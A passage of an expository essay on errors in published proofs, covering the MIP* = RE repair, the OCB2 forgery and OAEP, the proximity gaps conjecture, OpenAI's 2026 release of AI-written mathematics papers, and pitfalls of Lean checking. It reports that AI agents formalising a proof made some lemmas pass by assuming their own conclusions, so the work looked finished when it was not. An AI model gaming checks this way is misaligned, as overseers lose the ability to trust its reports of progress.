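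The error had lasted more than seven years when the five authors made it public. On 27 September 2020 they posted the replacement theorem and stated in the abstract that the mistake invalidated Vidick's main result and its later uses, so most people heard about the error and the repair together. Two days later Vidick wrote about it on his blog under the title "It happens to everyone…but it's not fun". Fortnow told his readers that the post describes "the angst of a major result falling apart temporarily". A revised version of MIP\* = RE also appeared that week.

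### A weaker theorem that was enough

The repair replaced Vidick's version of the test, which limits the total degree of a polynomial, with one that limits the degree in each variable separately. The polynomial $x^2y^2$ has degree 2 in each variable but total degree 4. In the simplest form of the new test, the verifier asks one prover for the polynomial along a random line parallel to an axis, and the other for its value at a point on that line.

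This test is easier to cheat. Suppose there are 100 variables and the permitted degree is $d$. One prover answers every question about a point from the forbidden polynomial $x_1^{d+1}$. That polynomial is constant along every line except those in the direction of $x_1$, so the other prover can reply zero on lines in that direction and give a permitted answer that matches on all other lines. They pass at least 99% of the time, but no permitted polynomial matches the first prover's answers at more than a fraction $(d+1)/q$ of the points.

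Any theorem about the new test must therefore allow an error that grows with the number of variables. The five authors proved that the provers' answers differ from those of a permitted polynomial with probability at most

$$\mathrm{poly}(m)\,\bigl(\mathrm{poly}(\varepsilon)+\mathrm{poly}(d/q)\bigr),$$

where each "poly" stands for an expression bounded by a constant times some fixed positive power. Since this bound may grow with $m$, the proof has no need to reset the error and can leave out consolidation. It starts instead from Ito and Vidick's 2012 argument, which the error had not touched, and extends it to higher degrees. To get from three provers to two, it uses other techniques from the papers with the gap, which were still sound.

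For MIP\* = RE and the NEEXP result, the verifier has enough time to make up for the weaker bound, but for small games it doesn't. Vidick explained in 2013 that repeating the game can offset this kind of loss, but that the repetitions make the game too large to prove NP-hardness.

| Result | What happened to it in 2020 |
|---|---|
| NEXP with three entangled provers (2012) | Unaffected |
| NP-hardness for three-player games (2013) | Lost its proof |
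| NP-hardness for two-player games (2017) | Withdrawn |
| Test for many entangled pairs (2018) | Restored |
| Small games for QMA (2018) | Lost its proof |
| NEEXP with two entangled provers (2019) | Restored |
| MIP\* = RE and the refutation of Connes's conjecture (2020) | Restored |

The restored theorem at the end of the chain re-establishes one claim from the withdrawn paper, that two entangled provers are enough for NEXP, because RE contains NEXP. It does not re-establish the NP-hardness results, because its verifier may ask much longer questions than the games in those results allow.

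### Why the repair was quick

The five people who wrote the replacement had between them written every paper in the chain that used the faulty theorem. They knew the theorem's techniques, and no outsider had to persuade them that something was wrong in the way that Simpson had tried to persuade Voevodsky. They could also identify exactly which results were at risk, and they listed them in the replacement paper with the kind of test and the number of provers that each one used.

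Vidick had stated his theorem precisely, with a definite test and bound, and this helped even more. Researchers who had used the theorem in later papers could ask whether a bound that grows with $m$ was enough for their results. Severi's readers often had no way to ask such a question.

However, good records would not have saved MIP\* = RE if it had needed a bound independent of $m$. The two-player paper had equally clear citations, but its authors withdrew it. Luck also helped, because a sound theorem from 2012 was close enough to build on.

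Having so few authors also meant that each new paper added little independent checking. Every paper in the chain had at least one author who had already worked on the low-degree theorem or later relied on it. Natarajan and Vidick's 2017 proof is the clearest example. It looked like a second analysis but contained the same faulty step as the first, just as Whaples's proof had contained Grunwald's mistake about powers of 2.

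### Later results and the Lean proof

Mathematicians kept building on MIP\* = RE after the repair. *Undecidability and incompleteness in quantum information theory and operator algebras* (2024) surveys consequences for operator algebras. In *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025), Lewis Bowen, Michael Chapman and Vidick finished refuting the conjecture, from probability theory, that finite networks can approximate certain random infinite ones. They needed a stronger form of MIP\* = RE that uses only a restricted kind of game, so they had to prove a new version of the compression theorem instead of citing the old one. They credit Mikael de la Salle, who was working to simplify the original proof, with a formalism that made their own proof easier to write.

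Manzoor's *There Is An Equivalence Relation Whose von Neumann Algebra Is Not Connes Embeddable* (2025) then used the stronger theorem to find a more structured counterexample to Connes's conjecture. Junqiao Lin's *MIPco=coRE* (2025) confirmed a conjecture from the MIP\* = RE paper about a broader model of entanglement.

All work that cites MIP\* = RE also relies on the replacement for Vidick's theorem, whose proof is about a hundred pages long. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under human supervision formalised that proof in Lean in 63 days. Their library has 126,367 lines.

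The agents also found errors in the replacement. The published theorem required a parameter $k$ to be at least $md$, but the proof needs at least $400md$. In one boundary case the theorem also allowed $k=0$, which the formal version has to exclude. Elsewhere the authors replaced one measurement with another and kept the error at $\zeta_1$, although the proposition they cited gives $\zeta_1+\sqrt{\zeta_2}$. With the corrected conditions, the theorem holds with the same final bound, and the team later proved a better one. So for nearly six years MIP\* = RE relied on a proof that still contained errors, though they were easy to repair.

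Lean's acceptance of each piece did not show that the pieces together proved the theorem. On 29 April 2026 the main theorem was the only one still marked as lacking a proof, yet 114 of the 283 statements in the project's plan were unfinished. The agents had sometimes made a lemma pass by assuming what it was supposed to prove. In one case they assumed that a measurement existed when the lemma was supposed to construct it. When supervisors had the agents restore the intended statements, the number of missing proofs rose from one to ten before falling to zero in May. One of the five people who proved the replacement theorem then helped check the final statement and every definition it uses.

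Vidick built on this library to complete a Lean proof of MIP\* = RE itself, which entered a public registry of formal proofs in October 2026. Ji and colleagues note that it departs slightly from the written argument, partly because it uses a more general theorem, which OpenAI had formalised, about playing many copies of a game at once. Each use of the low-degree theorem in the Lean proof must come with a proof that the theorem's conditions hold, so Lean would have rejected any use where the error was too large.

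There may now also be a refutation of Connes's conjecture that does not depend on the chain. Isaac Goldbring and Bradd Hart had already refuted it in a different way, using logic, but they too started from MIP\* = RE. Ji and colleagues mention recent AI-assisted work that led to further concrete counterexamples, including a 2026 paper by Vadim Alekseev, Jihao Liu and Andreas Thom on groups that are not hyperlinear. Any such group gives a counterexample to the conjecture. If the proof that one exists does not use MIP\* = RE, the conjecture would stay refuted even if someone found another gap in the chain.

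## OCB2: an encryption standard with a wrong security proof

The people who repaired the proof of MIP\* = RE could take several months because nobody stood to gain from exploiting the gap, but cryptographers can't count on that. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, an encryption method, with a proof that it was secure, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker could defeat it by doing a few additions.

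### What a security proof claims

Nobody knows how to prove unconditionally that a practical cipher is secure. Security proofs are therefore conditional, as proofs about AI systems would also have to be. They start from a component that people already trust and show how to turn any successful attack on the whole scheme into an attack on that component. OCB2's component is a block cipher, usually the widely used AES, which scrambles 128 bits at a time in a way that only someone with the secret key can undo. Minematsu (2018) sums up the claim for OCB in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*: if OCB with AES is insecure, someone can break AES. This was reassuring because cryptographers had attacked AES for years without success.

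OCB2 is supposed to keep a message secret and also to reveal any tampering. The sender attaches a tag to each encrypted message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. A forgery is an encrypted message that the sender never produced but the receiver accepts. According to Rogaway's theorem, an attacker's chance of forging a message is at most about

$$\frac{9.5\,q^2}{2^{128}}+\frac{1}{2^{\tau}}$$

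plus the chance of breaking AES, where $q$ is the number of times the sender and receiver use the block cipher and $\tau$ is the length of the tag in bits.

### The forgery

Here $E$ is the block cipher with its secret key, and $\oplus$ adds two blocks bit by bit without carrying, so any block added to itself gives zero. For each message the sender picks a nonce $N$, a value she never uses again, and computes $L=E(N)$, which stays secret. Doubling $L$ repeatedly gives the masks $2L, 4L, 8L$ and so on. This is a special kind of doubling, but the only property needed here is that $6L=4L\oplus2L$.

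The sender encrypts every block $M_i$ of the message except the last by adding a mask both before and after using the cipher:

$$C_i=2^iL\oplus E(2^iL\oplus M_i).$$

Cryptographers call this XEX. For the last block, number $m$, she adds the mask only beforehand, which they call XE:

$$C_m=M_m\oplus E(2^mL\oplus\ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is a block that records the length of $M_m$. The tag also uses XE. When the last block is full, the tag is $E(3\cdot2^mL\oplus M_1\oplus\dots\oplus M_m)$.

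Suppose an attacker can get the sender to encrypt a message of two full blocks, the first of which happens to be $\ell$. The attacker receives

$$C_1=2L\oplus E(2L\oplus\ell),\qquad C_2=M_2\oplus E(4L\oplus\ell).$$

He then sends the receiver a message of one block, $C'=C_1\oplus\ell$, with the same nonce and the tag $T'=M_2\oplus C_2$, which equals $E(4L\oplus\ell)$. The receiver treats $C'$ as a last block and decrypts it to

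$$M'=C'\oplus E(2L\oplus\ell)=2L\oplus\ell.$$

The correct tag for this message is $E(6L\oplus M')=E(6L\oplus2L\oplus\ell)=E(4L\oplus\ell)$. That is exactly $T'$, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

The sender and receiver call the block cipher seven times in total during the attack. With a 128-bit tag, the theorem puts the chance of success below one in $10^{35}$, but the attack succeeds every time. The attack would work just as well with a perfect block cipher, so the theorem itself is false, and the problem is more than a gap in its proof.

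### Two correct halves

Rogaway treated XE and XEX as two settings of a single building block, and labelled each use with the nonce and a position in the message. He proved that uses with different labels look unrelated, provided the user follows two rules: never run XE backwards, and never use both XE and XEX with the same label. He also proved that OCB2 would be secure if it were made from scrambling functions that really were unrelated.

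Both results are correct, but combining them requires OCB2 to follow the rules whatever an attacker does, and it doesn't. In the forgery, the sender treats position 1 as the first of two blocks and uses XEX there, but the receiver treats it as the last block and uses XE with the same nonce. This applies a sound theorem outside its conditions, like applying the four colour theorem to a map that includes Angola, which is in two separate pieces. Rogaway made this mistake in the same paper where he proved the theorem and stated its conditions.

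An honest sender never breaks the second rule, because she uses each nonce only once. But the rule can be broken when the receiver decrypts something the sender didn't write. In the 2004 paper's definition of a forgery, the attacker submits his attempt at the end, and the check of whether it is valid happens outside the experiment. Minematsu points out that the proof works only if the experiment includes this decryption, and that the paper covered this part of the argument only briefly.

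The error lasted fourteen years, although OCB got plenty of attention. Niels Ferguson, and later Sun and colleagues, described attacks that need about $2^{64}$ blocks of data, by which point the theorem's bound is no longer useful. Others studied what happens if a careless sender repeats a nonce, which the theorem doesn't allow. Nothing they found could contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover these cases. In 2013 Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda published security bounds for OCB under a weaker assumption about the cipher. They too believed that their result covered OCB2, but the forgery refuted that part of it.

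Inoue and Minematsu were rereading OCB2's security proof to learn from it and look for improvements when they noticed a small flaw. They were so sure of the design that they tried several times to repair the proof before they realised they had an attack.

### From one forgery to a full break

Inoue and Minematsu announced the forgeries in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* at the end of October 2018 and stated that their attacks did not break OCB2's privacy. Attacks that did break its privacy followed within a few weeks.

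The forged message is $2L\oplus\ell$, so an attacker who sees what the receiver decrypted can work out $L$. He then also knows that the cipher turns $2L\oplus\ell$ into $2L\oplus C_1$. If he can get the sender to use $2L\oplus\ell$ as the nonce for another message, he knows that message's secret value, $L'$, in advance. He can then make the sender compute $E(X)$ for any $X$ by choosing the block $M_i=X\oplus2^iL'$. This lets him forge any message.

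Bertram Poettering soon found an attack on secrecy, and Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, built on both reports to decrypt messages. An attacker who has intercepted an encrypted message of at least three blocks works out its $L$, swaps two of the blocks before the last one, and adjusts their masks. The sum of the message blocks stays the same, so the old tag is still valid and the receiver accepts the altered message. If the attacker can see the decrypted result, he can undo the swap to read the original.

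All these attacks need a receiver who will process the attacker's messages. Someone who only eavesdrops still can't read anything, because the part of the proof about eavesdroppers is sound. But a standard for authenticated encryption has to withstand active attackers too. Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer, called the story "terrifying" within days of the first report.

### What happened to the standard

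Rogaway and his colleagues had published an earlier version, OCB1, in 2001, and he and Ted Krovetz published OCB3 in 2011. The attacks don't work on either, because neither uses the same mask for both XE and XEX. OCB1 generates the mask for the last block differently. OCB3 uses XEX for a full last block, and separate masks for a partial one. OCB2 would be secure if it used XEX for the last block, which takes one more addition per message. This has been proved with nearly the same bound. But products that use the repaired version can't exchange messages with those that use the old one.

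In January 2019 the committee responsible for the standard, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that people should stop using OCB2 and that it was working to remove the method from the standard. ISO (2020) dropped OCB2 from the second edition, published in November 2020. That edition, which keeps the other five methods, is still current, and ISO last confirmed it in 2026.

The committee had not told Rogaway that it planned to adopt OCB2. If it had, he and Krovetz would have explained that they had already given up the method for a draft of OCB3, and OCB2 might have stayed out of the standard. They had changed the design for speed and simplicity, without knowing of any security problem. Rogaway's web page *OCB* (2023) now labels the 2004 version "Buggy! Don't use this."

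The damage from the error is hard to estimate. Patents had discouraged open-source programmers from using OCB2, so most of the affected products were probably commercial. Outsiders can't easily identify them, because data encrypted with OCB2 looks random.

### RSA-OAEP: a proof that worked only for RSA

An earlier error in one of Rogaway's proofs turned out much better. The RSA system encrypts a number $x$ as the remainder of $x^e$ on division by $n$. Anyone can do this with the public values $e$ and $n$, but only the owner of the private key can reverse it. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way to mix a message with random data before applying RSA or any similar one-way function $f$. The sender picks a random $r$, adds some zeros to the message $m$, and uses two hash functions $G$ and $H$ to compute

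$$s=(m\,\|\,0\dots0)\oplus G(r),\qquad t=r\oplus H(s).$$

She then sends $f(s,t)$. Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved this secure for every one-way $f$, even against an attacker who can get any other encrypted message decrypted. In 1998 OAEP became part of PKCS #1, the main standard for using RSA.

In 2001 Victor Shoup noticed that the proof covers only attackers who stop requesting decryptions once they have seen the ciphertext they want to read. He also showed that no proof of the usual kind could close the gap for every $f$. An $f$ could leave $s$ visible and hide only $t$, but let anyone add a chosen block to the hidden $t$. An attacker could then change some message bits in $s$, work out how $H(s)$ has changed, and add the same change to $t$. The receiver would recover the same $r$ and a message that differs from the original only in the bits the attacker chose.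 If the attacker can have the altered ciphertext decrypted, he can read the original message.

Later in 2001 Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that OAEP is secure with RSA, which does not behave like this imaginary function. RSA preserves multiplication, so anyone who can recover $s$ from encrypted messages can do it for two related messages and combine the results to find the whole input. Products that used RSA-OAEP therefore did not have to change. As with Voevodsky's lemma, users had needed only part of a claim that was too broad, though nobody knew this until the repair. The new proof also gives a weaker bound. It turns an attack on OAEP into a much less efficient attack on RSA, so it guarantees little at the key sizes then in use.

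### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes used the OAEP episode in a critique of "provable security" that they circulated in 2004. They objected to the word "proof", which suggests certainty to people who don't read the conditions, and preferred "reductionist argument". They complained that many reductions are too inefficient to mean much in practice, and that attackers needn't respect the definitions in a theorem. They also asked why nobody had noticed the flaw in such a well-known proof for seven years.

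A proof can even make a system less secure if designers use it to justify removing a safeguard. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a method for two parties to agree on a key. It was based on an older method, MQV, which checked that each party's public key was valid. HMQV left out this check because its proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes then found a flaw in the proof and showed how to attack versions of HMQV without the check.

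In 2006 Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied to Koblitz and Menezes, accusing them of basic philosophical errors and of misunderstanding the previous 25 years of theoretical cryptography. Others who defended security proofs accepted that some were wrong but thought they should be written and checked better. Around the time Rogaway published OCB2, he and Bellare warned that many proofs in cryptography had become practically impossible to verify. In 2005 Shai Halevi said that cryptographers produced more proofs than they carefully checked, and proposed software to take over the routine parts.

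OCB2 supports Koblitz and Menezes on how little checking proofs get, but it is weak evidence against having proofs at all. Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by reading the proof, which specified exactly which rules the scheme had to follow, after people looking for attacks had missed it for fourteen years. OCB3 has a proof of the same general kind, and its definition makes the choice between XE and XEX part of the label, so the same mistake is much harder to make. Minematsu concluded that the quality of a proof matters, and that active checking by third parties matters even more.

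Software can now do some of that checking. In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a proof, checked with the proof assistant Coq, that OAEP is secure under a suitable assumption about $f$. A proof assistant would probably have caught the error in OCB2, because Rogaway would have had to prove that every attack on OCB2 follows the two rules before using his result about XE and XEX. It could not have checked whether his definition of a forgery was the right one, or whether AES is secure.

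### The proximity gaps conjecture: an assumption in plain sight

Sometimes the weak point is an assumption that everyone knows about. Some blockchain systems use short proofs that a long computation was done correctly. To check such a proof, the verifier must test whether large tables of numbers are close to the values of low-degree polynomials, much as in the low-degree tests behind MIP\* = RE. It saves work by testing a random combination of the tables instead of each one.

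This is safe if the tables have a proximity gap, meaning that either every combination differs from some permitted polynomial in at most a fraction $\delta$ of its entries, or almost none does. Let $\rho$ be the number of coefficients a permitted polynomial can have, divided by the number of entries in the table. In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that the gap exists for $\delta$ up to $1-\sqrt\rho$, and conjectured that it exists for $\delta$ almost up to $1-\rho$.

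A larger $\delta$ makes the proofs shorter. If a table is wrong in a fraction $\delta$ of its entries, $k$ random spot checks all miss the errors with probability $(1-\delta)^k$. When $\rho=1/4$, each check at the proved limit misses with probability $1/2$, so the verifier needs 128 checks to reduce the chance of missing all the errors to $2^{-128}$. At the conjectured limit, each check misses with probability $1/4$, so 64 checks are enough. Several teams openly based their parameters on the conjecture.

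In November 2025 several groups of researchers disproved the conjecture. Very close to $1-\rho$, too many combinations can look right even though the tables are wrong. A summary on the blog of the security firm zkSecurity divided the parameters into those proved safe, those still conjectured to be safe and those now known to be unsafe. Designers could look up where their systems stood and move to safer parameters, though their proofs would be longer. That was far easier than finding every product that used OCB2. This doesn't mean the conjecture was a good assumption, and anyone who had treated it as proved was still exposed.

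Proof assistants can help keep such assumptions visible. zkSecurity's *Lean4 formalization of "A Simplified Round-by-round Soundness Proof of FRI"* describes a Lean version of the security proof for FRI, a widely used test of this kind. The Lean version, written with the help of AI tools, covers everything except one result cited from another paper, which the post identifies. It also includes a proof that the verifier accepts honest provers. Without that, the formal definition could have mistakenly described a verifier that rejects every prover, which would be secure but useless.

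## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: one sign error, three withdrawn papers

Other people took more than ten years to find the errors in each of the proofs by Kempe, Grunwald and Rogaway. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a single wrong sign. The correction was quick, but the release contained far more new mathematics than people could read in a year.

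### What OpenAI released

The manuscripts cover 372 problems. By OpenAI's count, its model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

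*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The company said it would fix errors quickly and keep every earlier version public. Its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions protocols for revising and citing the papers. So these proofs, unlike Grunwald's, were not yet accepted, but anyone could start citing them immediately.

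The problems the model failed to solve also affect how far we should trust its proofs for the others. Suppose that for one in a hundred (an invented figure) of the problems it can't solve, the model produces a convincing but wrong proof. It had about 3,600 such problems, so it would produce about 36 wrong proofs, equal to nearly a tenth of the 372 results. A low error rate per attempt can therefore leave many errors in the collection. Requiring a complete Lean proof of the right statement would screen them out.

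### How many papers had Lean code

Reports of the release differ on what share of the papers came with Lean code. Xena gives around 45%, Leech and colleagues 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* about a third.

The first two figures differ mainly because the 45% includes every paper with some Lean code, even if the code covers only part of the paper, while the 42% is meant to include only papers with a complete Lean certificate. Even the 42% may be too high, because Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Subtracting those leaves about 250, or 35% of 722 if each theorem has its own paper, which is close to Quanta's figure.

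By any of these counts, more than half of the papers (about 400) had no Lean code, including all three that were withdrawn.

### The wrong sign

One of the withdrawn manuscripts, dated 18 September, is about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. An abelian eightfold is a shape with eight complex dimensions, defined by polynomial equations, whose points we can add together. Each smaller shape inside it determines a class, which is an element of one of the eightfold's cohomology groups. Geometers call a class algebraic if it comes from a combination of these smaller shapes.

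According to the Hodge conjecture, every class that passes a certain test is algebraic. In 1977 André Weil drew attention to some classes that pass the test even though no smaller shapes seemed to produce them, which makes them a natural place to look for a counterexample. The manuscript claimed to prove that these classes are algebraic on one type of eightfold.

The proof relied on a classical theorem that applies only if a certain count is zero. The model took a sign in the calculation to be $+1$, which made the count zero. The correct sign was $-1$, which made the count nonzero, so the theorem did not apply and the proof failed. A simple expression that depends on a sign in this way is $1-s$, which equals 0 when $s=1$ and 2 when $s=-1$.

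Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the sign error in one paper invalidated a construction that two other papers used. OpenAI withdrew all three and recorded the withdrawals in a public change log. Each withdrawn paper has a note explaining the gap in its proof, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

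The claim about Weil classes may still be true. The Hodge conjecture implies it, and the wrong sign invalidates only this proof. The mistake resembles Rogaway's with OCB2, where he also applied a sound theorem without meeting its conditions.

In the older cases, dependent results built up over years. Here both dependent papers appeared on the same day as the paper they relied on, and the same model had written all three. Like the later papers in the chain behind MIP\* = RE, they added little independent checking. But having everything in one repository helped OpenAI find and withdraw the dependent papers quickly.

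A proof assistant would almost certainly have exposed the error. To use the classical theorem in Lean, the model would have had to prove that the count is zero, and no correct proof of that exists. However, formalising this paper would have been difficult, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, does not yet define the map that takes smaller shapes to their classes. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state it.

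The papers without Lean code may therefore be riskier than the rest, because they have missed a check and because some belong to fields where proofs are especially hard for both people and software to check. Xena's author also has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished. So missing Lean code may mean that the model tried and failed to formalise the paper, or only that it had not finished.

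### Corrections to fourteen other manuscripts

OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts in the first few days. According to 金融界, the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

If OpenAI repairs a proof and leaves the theorem unchanged, authors who have already cited the paper don't need to do anything. But if it corrects the statement or adds an assumption, the theorem may no longer cover what they relied on. They then have to check whether the corrected version is enough, as users of Vidick's low-degree theorem did. Keeping the old versions public makes this check possible, as long as authors record which version they used.

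### Results that rely on other papers in the release

The wrong sign affected a short chain, but other chains in the release have much more at stake. One paper addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a rational solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. A suitable definition of the whole numbers using equations over the rationals would have extended that result to rational solutions, but nobody had found one.

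The model's 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists does not need that definition. It relies on two other new papers in the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed either paper as of 10 October. A gap in either could leave the result about Hilbert's problem unproved, even if the 62 pages themselves contain no mistake.

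Another important result has much better support. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It proved the same for a wider family of functions. Four other papers in the release cite the paper. The result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is easy to check because it is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

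In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also implies that there are no zeros above 7/8. If the four papers use only the statement of the earlier theorem, an error in its 199-page proof would no longer invalidate them.

### Two earlier checks on OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI had already learned that it could misjudge its models' proofs. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that experts solved and then set as a test for AI. On 14 February 2026, OpenAI posted an internal model's attempts at all ten. For some problems, its staff had chosen the best of several attempts, and they had sometimes asked the model to explain a step more fully after hearing from experts.

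At first OpenAI thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said it was wrong, based on the organisers' official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI still thought at least five of the other attempts were likely to be right.

Within a week, outsiders had corrected the company's assessment of one of the ten proofs. But they had big advantages over anyone reading the October papers. They had only ten attempts to read, and the people who had set the problems already knew how to solve them. Most of the October problems had no known solution to compare with the model's.

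The second check concerned ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the collection as 249 pages on problems that had been stuck for at least ten years, with a Lean certificate for each result. Later that month, a note on the preprint server arXiv pointed out that one lemma had a condition the wrong way round.

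A printed lemma can contain a mistake like this even when Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised the results. While formalising, the model could state the lemma correctly without anyone correcting the manuscript.

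The Lean certificate therefore supports the theorem but not every line of the paper. Citing only the theorem is safe if its formal statement is correct, but anyone who copies the lemma from the manuscript may be using a false statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also differs from its Lean version.

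### How long it would take to read everything

Greiffenhagen's editors estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours. At that rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. The release has almost two papers per problem, so each result would need about 16 to 19 hours of refereeing, compared with an average of three hours of computing to produce it.

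This probably underestimates the work. Many of the papers solve problems that experts had been stuck on for years, and one is 199 pages long. The estimate also assumes ordinary refereeing, and a referee could easily miss a wrong sign, which can look as plausible as the right one. Different people can referee different papers at the same time, but each field has a limited number of people who understand its papers well enough to check them.

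Computers, however, are getting faster at checking proofs. In early September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November it said they could now do it in 30 hours. Faster checking can make a difference for long proofs such as Harald Helfgott's, which shows that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced his proof in 2013, fixed problems in the first version, and ended up with more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026 it had been fully formalised, according to Quanta.

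Faster formalisation could check many of the papers that nobody has time to referee, but it doesn't explain why the theorems are true. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in the papers, they could use them for many other things. He sees that as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

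Five weeks after the release, Xena still counted three withdrawn papers. This is mildly reassuring, but we can't treat three out of 722 as the error rate, because it includes only the fatal errors that somebody found. Xena also wrote that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet done the systematic tests needed to know what the code proves.

Published human work also contains more errors than its readers notice. Quanta reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom described them as minor and correctable. A similar search through OpenAI's manuscripts would probably find errors beyond those in the 17 papers that the company withdrew or revised in the first few days.

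### Responses to the release

The Association for Human Mathematics, a voluntary group of professional mathematicians, condemned the release on 7 October. It said that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted the statement. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw any paper it couldn't repair. Aaronson pointed out that the association speaks only for its members. He wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but noted that many people had mocked the group's complaint that mathematicians had not asked for this work.

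A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to stop using private models to attempt hard mathematics problems, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of its advice, but still used a private model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders therefore can't repeat most of the attempts, which makes it harder for them to learn how often the model produces wrong proofs.

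In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), formal proof experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but they were alarmed by calls after the release to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

arXiv, where most mathematicians post their preprints, has limited submissions. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the cap in the same week as the release. A limit like this can slow the flow of papers to readers who are already overloaded, but it would not have stopped OpenAI, which put its manuscripts in its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub.

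STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its committee said that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public, with authors' names attached. Every paper needs a video of one of its authors explaining the work. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in previous years.

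The video requirement may do more to catch errors than the limit on papers. Severi and Voevodsky both found mistakes in their own proofs while lecturing on them, and an author who has to explain an argument may also notice a step that doesn't work. Most of OpenAI's manuscripts had no human author to do this. The company has said it will pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on AI-produced results, where other mathematicians could work through the proofs and explain them to one another.

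## What a proof checked in Lean can still get wrong

None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code, but whether the papers with Lean code are safe depends on what the code proves and how carefully people have checked it.

An author first states the theorem in Lean, with any definitions that the existing libraries lack. The author or an AI system then writes a proof. Lean's front end expands this into a much longer proof that spells out every step, and the kernel checks the result. In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel checks a proof by working out the type of every expression in it. One statement, `False`, is a type with no objects. Every other statement follows from it, so if the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it will accept a proof of anything.

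On his blog, Xena, Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the written theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

### Statements that don't match

Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance:

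$$\forall\,a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge3\;\Rightarrow\;a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this statement is false. It still compiles because it is well formed, but a proof of it won't.

Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to exclude zero by adding the condition $abc>0$ but typed $abc<0$. No natural numbers satisfy that condition, so the theorem would be trivially true because it applies to nothing, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

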